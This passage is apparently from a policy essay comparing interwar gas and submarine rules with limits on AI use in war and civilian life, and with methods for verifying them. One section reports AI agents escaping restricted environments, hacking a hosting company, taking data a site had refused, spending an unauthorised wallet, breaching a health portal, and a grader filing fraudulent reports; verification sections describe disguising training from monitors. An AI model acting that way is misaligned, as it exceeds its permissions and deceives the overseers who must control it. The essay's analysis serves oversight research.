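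Bessent described the agreement in three ways, and they don't mean the same thing:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of route. The second covers only major actions, but seems to apply throughout them. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so a general could approve an offensive and then leave AI systems to pick the targets. Bessent also did not explain what makes an action "major", or whether being "involved" means approving a decision or just being told about it.

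China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against its safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence doesn't mention military action, and it reports a statement by Xi, not an agreement between the two men. Xinhua uses the words "the two sides agreed" elsewhere in the account, about an action plan for relations between the countries, so the difference may well be deliberate.

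The White House issued a fact sheet on the whole trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), but the Reuters report of a military agreement relied on Bessent's interview. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

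Treasury Secretary Bessent's summary on television is poor evidence of what China thinks it promised. That doesn't mean he made the agreement up. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with a conversation that went further, and both governments had reason to want something to announce. The evidence for the 2024 understanding is much stronger, because both governments wrote down the same commitment.

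The presidents had already taken a related step at a summit in Washington in September. Both governments said afterwards that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These plans don't restrict any use of AI, but they might help one government ask the other whether an incident was an accident.

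### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Unlike everything above, the European Union's AI Act is law and has penalties. Article 5 forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI for certain purposes, so it covers the company that sells a system as well as the person who uses it. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August of that year, a violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

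As adopted in 2024, the article lists eight practices:

- manipulating people, by methods such as subliminal techniques, in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
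- building facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of the internet or CCTV footage;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer things like race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

The ban on untargeted scraping is the closest in the list to an unconditional rule like "no gas". Several of the others look total, but their definitions include conditions that someone has to judge, such as whether harm was "significant" or bad treatment was unjustified.

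The last item has the most elaborate conditions. Police may use live identification only where "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes: to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop and delete the data. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

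National authorities enforce Article 5, but many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. Before the Act existed, European regulators had used data protection law against one of the listed practices. In 2024, for example, the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, €30.5 million. The case shows that a regulator can identify and punish this sort of use, but the fine was not imposed under the AI Act.

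The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore lawfully use AI in ways that would get a shopping centre fined millions of euros.

### Limits that companies set

AI companies can restrict by contract how customers use their models. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department on terms that excluded mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

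Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He also argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He meant only the limit on surveillance to last, because he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The department held that the law already determined what it could do, and that a supplier should not add further limits.

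The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

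These cases are about whether the government may punish a company for its terms, but they can't make the department buy AI from a company whose terms it dislikes. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract allowed use for all lawful purposes but also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. How much the two companies' limits differed depends on contract language and on what the law allows.

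A company can also limit what it does with its own systems. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. This rule binds only OpenAI, which can change it at any time. It covers models in training but not released products, many of which search the web for their users.

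### The limits compared

The table sorts the main restrictions by the part of the deployment mode each mostly affects. For instance, a limit on autonomous weapons restricts a system's authority by requiring a person's approval. Some restrictions affect more than one part.

| Deployment mode | Restriction | Total or conditional | Who is bound | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
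| Task | EU: untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | Total use ban | Companies and public bodies, except for defence and national security | Law since February 2025 |
| Task | EU: inferring emotions at work or in education | Conditional use rule | The same | Law since February 2025 |
| Task | Anthropic: mass domestic surveillance | Total use ban | Customers who accept its terms | Contract term that the US Defense Department rejected |
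| Authority | Anthropic: fully autonomous weapons | Total use ban, until the technology is more reliable | Customers who accept its terms | Contract term that the US Defense Department rejected |
| Authority | Biden and Xi: AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Total use ban | The United States and China, politically | Matching statements from 2024, without legal force |
| Authority | First tier: autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war | Total use ban, close to a limit on type | Nobody yet | Proposed; talks in 2027 and 2028 |
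| Connection | OpenAI: live internet access during frontier training | Total use ban | OpenAI | Company rule |
| Human approval | Second tier: human control and judgment over other autonomous weapons | Conditional use rule | Nobody yet | Proposed; talks in 2027 and 2028 |
| Human approval | Trump and Xi: a person involved in major military action | Conditional use rule | The United States and China, if Bessent's account is right | Reported by Bessent; absent from China's account |
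| Human approval | EU: live identification by police in public places | Conditional use rule | Police forces | Law since February 2025 |

### Why not limit computing power instead?

None of these rules reduces the number of chips anyone owns. A cap on computing power would, and it would apply to both a weather service and a weapons laboratory before either had done anything wrong. It would also fix how countries rank in computing power. Japan came to resent the battleship ratio of 1922 as a mark of inferiority, and China would have similar reasons to refuse a cap that preserved an American lead, while the United States would be unlikely to give up that lead. A limit on use avoids this dispute because both countries can keep their chips and add more. It also requires no inspectors at the outset, although it is unclear whether anyone could verify compliance.

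Bessent made the political advantage fairly explicit. He said in an interview that the understanding with China had "nothing to do with competition", and also that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. That week his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It was trying to limit China's computing power through its own trade rules, without China's consent, while seeking China's agreement only on how AI is used.

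Some governments resist limits on use as well. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm to civilians, so it saw a ban as a loss. It could accept the principle of human control because it would decide for itself what human control meant.

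## Which AI limits resemble the gas ban, and which the submarine rules?

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons looks most like the gas ban, because governments can obey it without giving up anything they badly want. A rule that a person must approve each attack by an autonomous weapon looks most like the submarine rules. In Ukraine, radio jamming already makes that approval harder to give, much as guns on merchant ships made it dangerous for a submarine to surface.

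The table applies four questions from the interwar cases to five restrictions on AI.

| Restriction | Is the line clear? | Can a user obey and still get the benefit? | Do leaders control those who apply it? | Can a victim answer in kind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes, for the decision itself | Almost entirely | Yes, tightly | Yes, but it probably wouldn't see the breach |
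| No major military action by AI alone | No | Yes, if only the launch needs a person | Mostly | Yes, if it could recognise a breach |
| Human control over autonomous weapons | No | Less and less near the front | Only partly | Yes, between well-armed states |
| EU bans on named civilian uses | In some cases | Mostly | Yes, through company managers | No, but a regulator can fine the offender |
| No live internet access for models in training | Yes | Mostly | Not fully: agents have escaped earlier restrictions | No |

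### Nuclear launch

The rule that a person must make the decision to fire a nuclear missile is about as easy to state as "no gas". Countries also give up little by obeying it. A nuclear force is useful mainly because enemies believe it would survive an attack and fire back, and missile submarines hidden at sea can wait for a president to decide. Countries are tempted to automate the decision mainly because they fear a surprise attack would kill their leaders first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s, and by most accounts even it left the last step to officers in a bunker.

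Controlling subordinates is not much of a problem either, because this promise restrains the leaders who make it, whereas any submarine captain could break Article 22 on his own.

The threat of retaliation, which helped uphold the gas ban, would probably do less to uphold limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an adversary probably could not see whether a country was keeping such limits. Gas attacks left burned victims and witnesses, but a government that handed the launch decision to software might leave no visible sign until the missiles flew. Even if a rival found out, it could answer in kind only by automating its own arsenal, which would put both countries in more danger.

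Fear of retaliation therefore can't protect this limit as it protected the gas ban in 1944. Leaders will probably keep to it because they don't want to give the decision away. If so, the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024 deserves only a little of the credit. The promise could matter more if warning times shrink, or if a government comes to trust its software more than its officers. Lamberth and Scharre note that states sometimes find it easier to ban a weapon that their armed forces don't yet rely on, which is a good reason to settle this rule now.

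### Major military action

The American delegate Elihu Root refused to define a merchant ship in 1922 because he thought everyone knew what one was. The meaning of a "major military action" is less obvious, but Bessent left the term undefined when he described what Trump and Xi had agreed. A warship's automatic defences might fire at fifty missiles in a minute, but that would hardly be an offensive. An AI agent might shut down a power grid without firing anything. When he announced the agreement in an interview, Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported, but he didn't say whether a cyberattack could count as a major action.

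If the rule covers only the launch of an operation, armies can obey it easily, because they spend days or weeks planning an offensive and lose nothing by waiting for a general's approval. But the rule would then forbid very little, since no general staff is known to want software to decide when to start a war. If the rule covers every important decision during the operation, it becomes much harder to obey, for the same reasons that it is hard to require human approval for autonomous weapons.

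On either reading, a breach would be hard to prove. To a country under attack, tanks and missiles look the same whether a person or an AI gave the order. The accused government could always produce a general who said he had approved the attack. The victim would presumably fight back, but because it had been attacked, not because of how its enemy had used AI.

### What human approval costs in combat

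Article 22 required a submarine captain to stop and inspect a ship before sinking it. A rule requiring human approval for drone attacks places a similar demand on the drone's operator. The drone sends camera images over a radio link, and the operator decides whether they show a lawful target. The drone attacks only after the operator sends approval back over the same link. This takes time, attention and a working connection, and an enemy can interfere with all three.

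Faster attacks leave less time for a person to approve each shot. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away arrives in 83 seconds. A sailor could approve a shot at one missile in that time, but if twenty arrived together he would have about four seconds for each. Navies long ago stopped requiring separate approval for such shots. Since about 1980 the American Phalanx gun has been able to find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, once its crew has switched it on.

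Large numbers of drones use up the operator's attention. If checking a target takes 30 seconds, checking one for each of a hundred drones would take one person 50 minutes. An army could assign more operators, but it would then lose much of the reduction in staff that made autonomous drones attractive.

The resemblance to 1939 is closest with jamming. A jammer drowns the radio signal in noise, so the operator loses the picture and the drone stops receiving orders. Jamming an enemy's drones is as lawful as arming a merchant ship was. But guns on British merchant ships gave German submarine crews a reason to attack without warning, and Russian jamming gives Ukrainian engineers a reason to build drones that can work without an operator. In both cases a sensible defence makes it harder for the enemy to obey a rule that protects the defender. Transmitting by radio can also reveal the operator's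 position, as it could a submarine's.

### The evidence from Ukraine

Armies in Ukraine are already adapting to jamming. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones into use in Ukraine"; Valle, 2026) describes drones that people fly by hand until they are near the target, when a neural network recognises the object and steers the last stretch. In August, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could finish a mission after Russian jamming had cut the link (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, "Even though the Russians are jamming communications", 2026). By October, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026), the use of AI-guided drones in the war was growing, and jamming might be losing its effect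 on them.

Whether these drones would break a rule on human approval depends on whether the operator chooses the target before the link fails. If he has picked out a tank and the drone then follows it without the link, a person has approved the attack, though nobody can stop it if the crew climbs out and surrenders. If the drone searches for a target after the link fails, no person has approved that particular attack.

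Some cases fall in between. Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda article *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator") quotes an enthusiast who says that you may not see the target, but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square. An operator who can't see the target can approve the attack only by trusting that the AI has marked it correctly.

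There is good evidence that drones steer themselves over the last stretch. The evidence that drones search for targets on their own is weaker, and people in units that use a weapon have some reason to advertise it. Valle also suggests that armed forces probably don't want full autonomy, though it may be technically possible. One reason might be that Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that chose its own targets could easily hit its own side.

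How hard the rule is to obey also depends on where the drone is. Dönitz thought the prize rules were workable far out in the Atlantic but very hard to follow near the British coast. An operator who sends a drone against a fuel depot can choose the target before take-off without losing anything. Near the front, targets move and jamming is widespread, so a drone that waits for approval may lose its target.

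A submarine that surfaced risked the lives of its whole crew, while a drone that waits for approval risks only itself, so each decision to obey is much less dangerous than it was for a submarine captain. But drone units have to make that decision far more often, and when they miss an attack, the infantry they were protecting may be killed or wounded.

A rule requiring human control does badly on the other tests too. States disagree about what "context-appropriate human control and judgment" requires. Small units would have to apply the rule, and the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't might be a software setting. Even a government that wanted to comply might therefore not know what its brigades were doing. Russia and Ukraine can both answer autonomous drones with their own, but neither can easily tell from the wreckage whether an operator approved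 the last attack, a problem that stray bombs also posed in 1940.

Ukraine also has strong reasons not to wait for the diplomats. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* discusses how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. Aneurin Bevan raised much the same problem about submarines in 1935.

### Limits on targets, places and time

Armies could instead set limits before a weapon takes off. They might allow a drone to attack only armoured vehicles, inside a square five kilometres across, for twenty minutes, after which it must land or disarm itself. These limits work without a radio link, so jamming doesn't make them harder to keep. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended limits on targets, area and duration, along with human supervision. The Phalanx gun already works roughly this way, firing only at fast objects approaching its ship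 and only while the crew has it switched on. These limits are probably why few people campaign against it.

Some of these limits are more reliable than others. A time limit needs only a clock. A limit on area requires the drone to determine its position, and armies jam satellite navigation as well as radio links. A limit on targets requires it to identify objects correctly. LB.ua's article also considers whether dummy targets can mislead AI guidance, and a system that mistakes a plywood tank for a real one might also mistake a tractor for a tank.

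Such limits have a mixed history. Lamberth and Scharre list several rules about places that states adopted early and have mostly kept, including bans on military bases in Antarctica and on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed. These are encouraging, but no government badly wanted to fight in those places. Limits on targets have a worse record, as the bombing of cities showed.

Bombing may be too pessimistic a comparison. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states might have controlled bombers and submarines more effectively if the balance between those weapons and the defences against them had developed differently. British bomber crews in 1941 couldn't have obeyed Article 24 of the Hague air rules at night, because they often couldn't find the right town. A drone that can recognise a tank from a kilometre away could in principle keep to a list of permitted targets. But better recognition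 wouldn't help if commanders decided to attack things that weren't on the list, as Britain did in 1942.

The simplest limit on targets is Volker Türk's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It is clearer than a requirement for "human control", but both armies in Ukraine use small drones heavily against soldiers on foot. The ban would require them to give up one of the uses they value most, and the submarine rules failed because they required the same of navies.

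Limits on duration and area seem the most likely of these options to survive a war, especially for weapons that attack objects such as missiles and radars. These limits would prevent less harm than a rule requiring a person to approve every attack, if armies obeyed that rule. But armies under heavy jamming probably wouldn't obey it for long.

### Civilian uses

The European bans on civilian uses don't closely resemble either the gas ban or the submarine rules. Most of the organisations they cover can obey without losing much. A school that may not use AI to infer its pupils' emotions can still teach them, and an employer who wants to know how the staff feel can ask them. A company whose product depends on scraped photographs of faces loses far more, but there are few such companies and they don't write the law. The police wanted live facial recognition more than schools wanted emotion detectors,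 and the rule for police use has exceptions.

Courts will have to interpret the vaguer bans. Vagueness matters less here than in war, because a company can ask a lawyer or wait for a ruling, which a bomber crew over the Ruhr could not do. Managers can also discipline or dismiss employees who break the rules, and they risk large fines if they don't.

Retaliation has no role here, because someone whose face a company has scraped can't do anything equivalent to the company. Between states, that would be a serious weakness, as Ethiopia found. Inside a country, the victim can complain to a regulator, who can punish the company without also breaking the rule. If the regulator makes a mistake, the company can appeal, which neither Britain nor Germany could do in August 1940.

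### Agents that exceed their instructions

OpenAI's ban on live internet access for its most advanced models in training is perhaps the clearest of the five limits, since a computer either has a live connection or doesn't. The company probably gives something up by obeying it, because a model that will later work on the web would benefit from practice there. Engineers can replace some of that practice with stored copies of websites. The ban applies only during training, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats use inside the company and release to the public as separate stages with their own safeguards.

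The harder problem is that the model itself may break the rule. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then improved its security, but not by enough, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). In September agents again escaped a restricted environment, which led to the pause in training and the ban on live internet access.

OpenAI has also published a list of its agents' misconduct. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the list contained 19 cases by mid-October, the earliest from January. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the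 testers had not given it. Both models wrote down doubts about whether they had permission or were acting ethically, then went ahead.

The best-documented case is a breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

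| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, working on a request to research medical spending, gets into the portal and takes public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team finds and records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the Australian agency keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
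| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the data were aggregated statistics and the agent had not accessed any individual's medical records. He called the impact "relatively minor" but the delay in reporting the breach unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

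These agents failed in a different way from Lemp, who said he had mistaken the *Athenia* for a warship. The model that took the hospital data and the one that spent the cryptocurrency seem to have understood their situation well enough to question their own conduct, but they then found reasons to dismiss their doubts. The second model reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

Training may have encouraged this. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has argued that the programs that score a model's work sometimes missed cheating and rewarded it, which made the model more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, the AI grader didn't consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. On 6 October another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. Legro attributed much of what navies and air forces did in the Second World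 War to habits they had formed in peacetime. Training may also give AI agents habits, including some that their developers didn't intend.

Scale makes this worse because every copy of a model is likely to have the same faults, whereas a captain with poor judgement endangers only the ships near one submarine. In OpenAI's favour, the review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so the known cases are an extremely small share. But rare faults will still appear in billions of runs, and one serious breach of a military rule could start a crisis.

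Unlike Germany in 1939, OpenAI admitted what had happened, but it was slower than it needed to be. The German navy had to wait more than three weeks for Lemp to bring his submarine home before it could question him properly. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, which its own agent had caused, and another four to tell the victim. Australia could wait for an explanation about medical statistics, but a government that found a foreign AI agent inside its air defence network might have only hours to decide whether someone had ordered an attack.

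### Where the comparison breaks down

Gas was a substance, and a chemist could usually tell whether a shell contained it. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, and a promise of "No AI" to nineteenth-century governments promising "No industrialization". An army that promised to give up AI wouldn't know whether that meant its guided missiles, its translation software or both. So the simple wording that helped the gas ban isn't available for AI as a whole.

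Limits on AI may still be possible for particular uses. Chemistry and the internal combustion engine were general technologies too, and states managed to write rules for gas shells, submarines and aircraft. When those rules failed, unclear definitions were rarely the reason. In 1995 governments also banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. That rule depends on the weapon's purpose and sets no limit on the laser's power, and Lamberth and Scharre consider it a success so far. A rule against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons likewise depends on what the AI is used for.

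In the 1920s, exaggerated claims about gas frightened the public into wanting a ban. Exaggeration about AI may have the opposite effect. Lamberth and Scharre worry that armed forces that see AI as "game-changing" will be reluctant to give up any use of it, even one that turns out to have little value.

Private companies also have a larger role than they did between the wars. Germany's navy owned its submarines and could change their orders by radio. Governments now buy AI from companies that write the software and may run it on their own computers. A supplier can refuse to allow a particular use, as Anthropic did, whereas no shipyard could limit how a navy used its torpedoes. Companies can also cause incidents that no government ordered. Australia's intruder in 2026 came from an American company doing research. In 1937, by contrast, the governments at Nyon knew that a state was behind the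 submarine attacks in the Mediterranean, because no private firm had submarines there.

Australia treated the breach as a matter for its own law, setting up a taskforce to find out whether OpenAI had acted illegally and whether existing laws were adequate. The incident has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The League of Nations could send committees to look at bombed towns in Spain, but it had no court that could try the pilots. Domestic law can therefore support complicated conditional rules that would probably fail between countries at war. This helps much more with scraped photographs and runaway research agents than with nuclear weapons and armed drones, because the governments using those weapons would have to enforce the rules on themselves.

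## Could anyone verify that an AI system is used only as agreed?

A gas attack leaves evidence on its victims' bodies, as doctors found in Ethiopia and China. But a missile leaves the same crater whether an officer or a computer approved the launch. The evidence of which one approved it stays with the attacker, in its computers, its files and the memories of its staff.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, cites a *Military Times* investigation into the strike. The likely cause was that Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses to process intelligence, had out-of-date data that still listed the school as a military compound. Outsiders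 could identify the missile and count the dead, but they could not determine from the wreckage how long anyone had looked at the target, or whether that person had simply trusted the software.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

Inspectors could start counting AI chips almost immediately, but a count doesn't show what the chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report on verification describes inspectors who visit data centres, check the chips for tampering and set up cameras. MIRI is a research institute that wants governments to halt advanced AI development.

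*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most detailed study of the wider problem. It gives four reasons why rules on using AI are generally harder to check than rules on developing it. People use the same model in many places and for many purposes. Checking what they do with it exposes more private or secret information. A small amount of use can do great harm, so a verifier may have to examine a large share of all use. And most methods of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer take many times longer than producing the answer.

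The same answer can also be acceptable in one setting and not in another. A list of flaws in a bank's software is useful to the bank's security staff and to a thief. Even a perfect record of what a model produced might therefore not show whether someone broke a rule.

### Sealed records

The most direct method is to have the computers record which model ran, on what input and with what result. The operator can keep these records private and still prove later that nobody has altered them. A computer turns each record into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, using a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. The operator gives the verifier the fingerprint immediately but keeps the record. When the operator later reveals the record, the verifier repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed even one letter, the fingerprints won't match.

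This prevents later tampering, but the record may have been false from the start. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for checking commercial AI services, calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". An operator could run a forbidden model and record a permitted one, or record nothing.

One remedy is for the chip to sign the record itself, using a secret key locked inside it. Some leading AI chips can already do this. But the verifier must then trust the chip's manufacturer, and MIRI warns that current security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. Anyone with the key could sign false records. Two rival governments would also have to agree on whose chips to trust. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip after it is made, except perhaps by methods that would destroy it.

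The other remedy is to monitor the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would fingerprint and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for all of that traffic, so it could not leave something out unnoticed. The proposal does not cover whether the declared work was allowed. The device would suit a limit on connections, such as OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training, because it could detect forbidden traffic directly.

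### Telling training from serving

A rule might allow a data centre to serve a model, meaning run it for users, but not to train a new one. In training, the computer repeats three steps: the model makes predictions, the computer works out how to correct them, and it updates the model's internal numbers. Serving involves only the predictions. The chip's power use dips briefly during each update, and a sensor on the power supply can detect the dip.

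In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector built from examples of the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which scattered small updates among long stretches of serving, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule to detect a dip in the power signal raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

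But a verifier can't prepare for every way of disguising prohibited work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore recorded only permitted work and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 bursts of training hidden in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

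The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because an operator could secretly train a model during the recording. Adding 18 short stretches of training to 340 of permitted work was enough to hide one form of disguised training completely, and the monitor gave no warning. Allied inspectors in Germany had a similar problem in the 1920s, because they never learned how many weapons there had been to begin with.

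Both experiments used one chip, but a large data centre has many thousands. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whether a single meter for a whole facility could reveal undeclared training. Finding a hidden facility is harder still. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 1,000 advanced chips draws about one megawatt, and an outside observer could not tell it from a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse by its power use.

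These measurements could help verify limits on use only in a narrow way. They might show that a data centre was running models rather than training them, but they could not show whether it was running them for a school or an artillery battery.

### Running the work again

A verifier can check whether the declared model produced an answer by giving that model the same input on a trusted computer and comparing the results. The two answers often differ even when the declared model produced both, because language models usually choose words partly at random and tiny rounding differences between computers can change the result. In one test, researchers turned the randomness off, gave a model the same input 1,000 times and still got 80 different answers.

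*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) largely solved this by having the operator and the verifier share the number that determines the model's random choices. More than 98 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) then matched. The verifier could reliably detect within 300 tokens when an operator had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model.

A stronger method, the zero-knowledge proof, shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. It was far too slow when Karvonen and colleagues wrote. They cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove each token from a fairly small model. *FlashProve-Next* adds that full proofs of this kind cover a simplified copy of the model, which can differ from the one that runs.

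Rerunning the work requires a computer that the parties can trust. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests using simple checking code that people can monitor closely, perhaps on several servers run by independent teams. For rival states, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together, where neither could read the other's data.

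They also suggest checking a random sample, which the verifier would choose only after the operator had handed over the fingerprints. Sampling works well against routine cheating. If one answer in a thousand breaks the rule, a check of 3,000 answers has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. If only one answer in a million does, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. One unauthorised strike could start a crisis, so sampling is much better suited to commercial services than to weapons.

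### Inspectors and insiders

For 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes the arrangement as part of a study of 99 inspection mechanisms in 33 treaties. The inspectors were looking for a large object with a known shape. Inspectors in a data centre would see the same racks of chips whatever the software was doing, so they would need access to the software and the skill to understand it. People with that skill may be hard to hire, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

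Insiders can reveal what people used an AI system for, which technical methods mostly can't. A drone operator, for example, knows whether anyone really looks at the targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper rates whistleblower programmes as ready to use, but nobody can say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

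| Method | What it can show about use | What it can miss | Maturity in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed and sealed records | Which model ran, when and on what data | Work that nobody recorded; the purpose | Some chips can sign records; gateway devices are at an early stage |
| Power measurements | Whether chips were training or serving | Which model they served, and for whom | Laboratory tests on single chips |
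| Running samples again | Whether the declared model produced the recorded answer | Rare violations; the purpose | Working software and a small pilot |
| Inspections | Equipment, connections and settings on the day | Later changes to software | Long used for other weapons |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Purposes, orders and habits | Anything insiders don't know or won't reveal | Available now, with unpredictable results |

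*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that most of the methods best suited to verifying a treaty needed more research or were speculative, and that the methods ready for use would help a treaty much less.

### Data centres and drones

Harack and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet verify compliance with detailed rules about computing in data centres, but that with a serious effort, governments could probably make this possible within a few years. A crash programme covering a few important data centres might take about a year, and a more robust system covering more of them might take one to three years. They reached this view despite some deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it.

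The estimate depends on governments wanting such a system, and there is little sign yet of a crash programme to build one. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that copies network traffic and reruns work on a single rack of chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has let a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish the results, including the failures.

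Harack and colleagues were much less hopeful about mobile devices such as weapons. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. An army could change a drone's software as soon as the inspectors had left. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe don't help much, because they are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and a drone can carry its own small computer.

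The political obstacles are worse, since an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to work out how to defeat it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may want to prove to each other that their drones require a person's involvement. Special hardware might make that possible, but Harack and colleagues think the least speculative way to prove which model a weapon contains would need several years of work and might not succeed.

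### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states often refuse inspections even when both sides would benefit from a limit. Inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see where the country is weak. Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. A deal without inspections can hold only if

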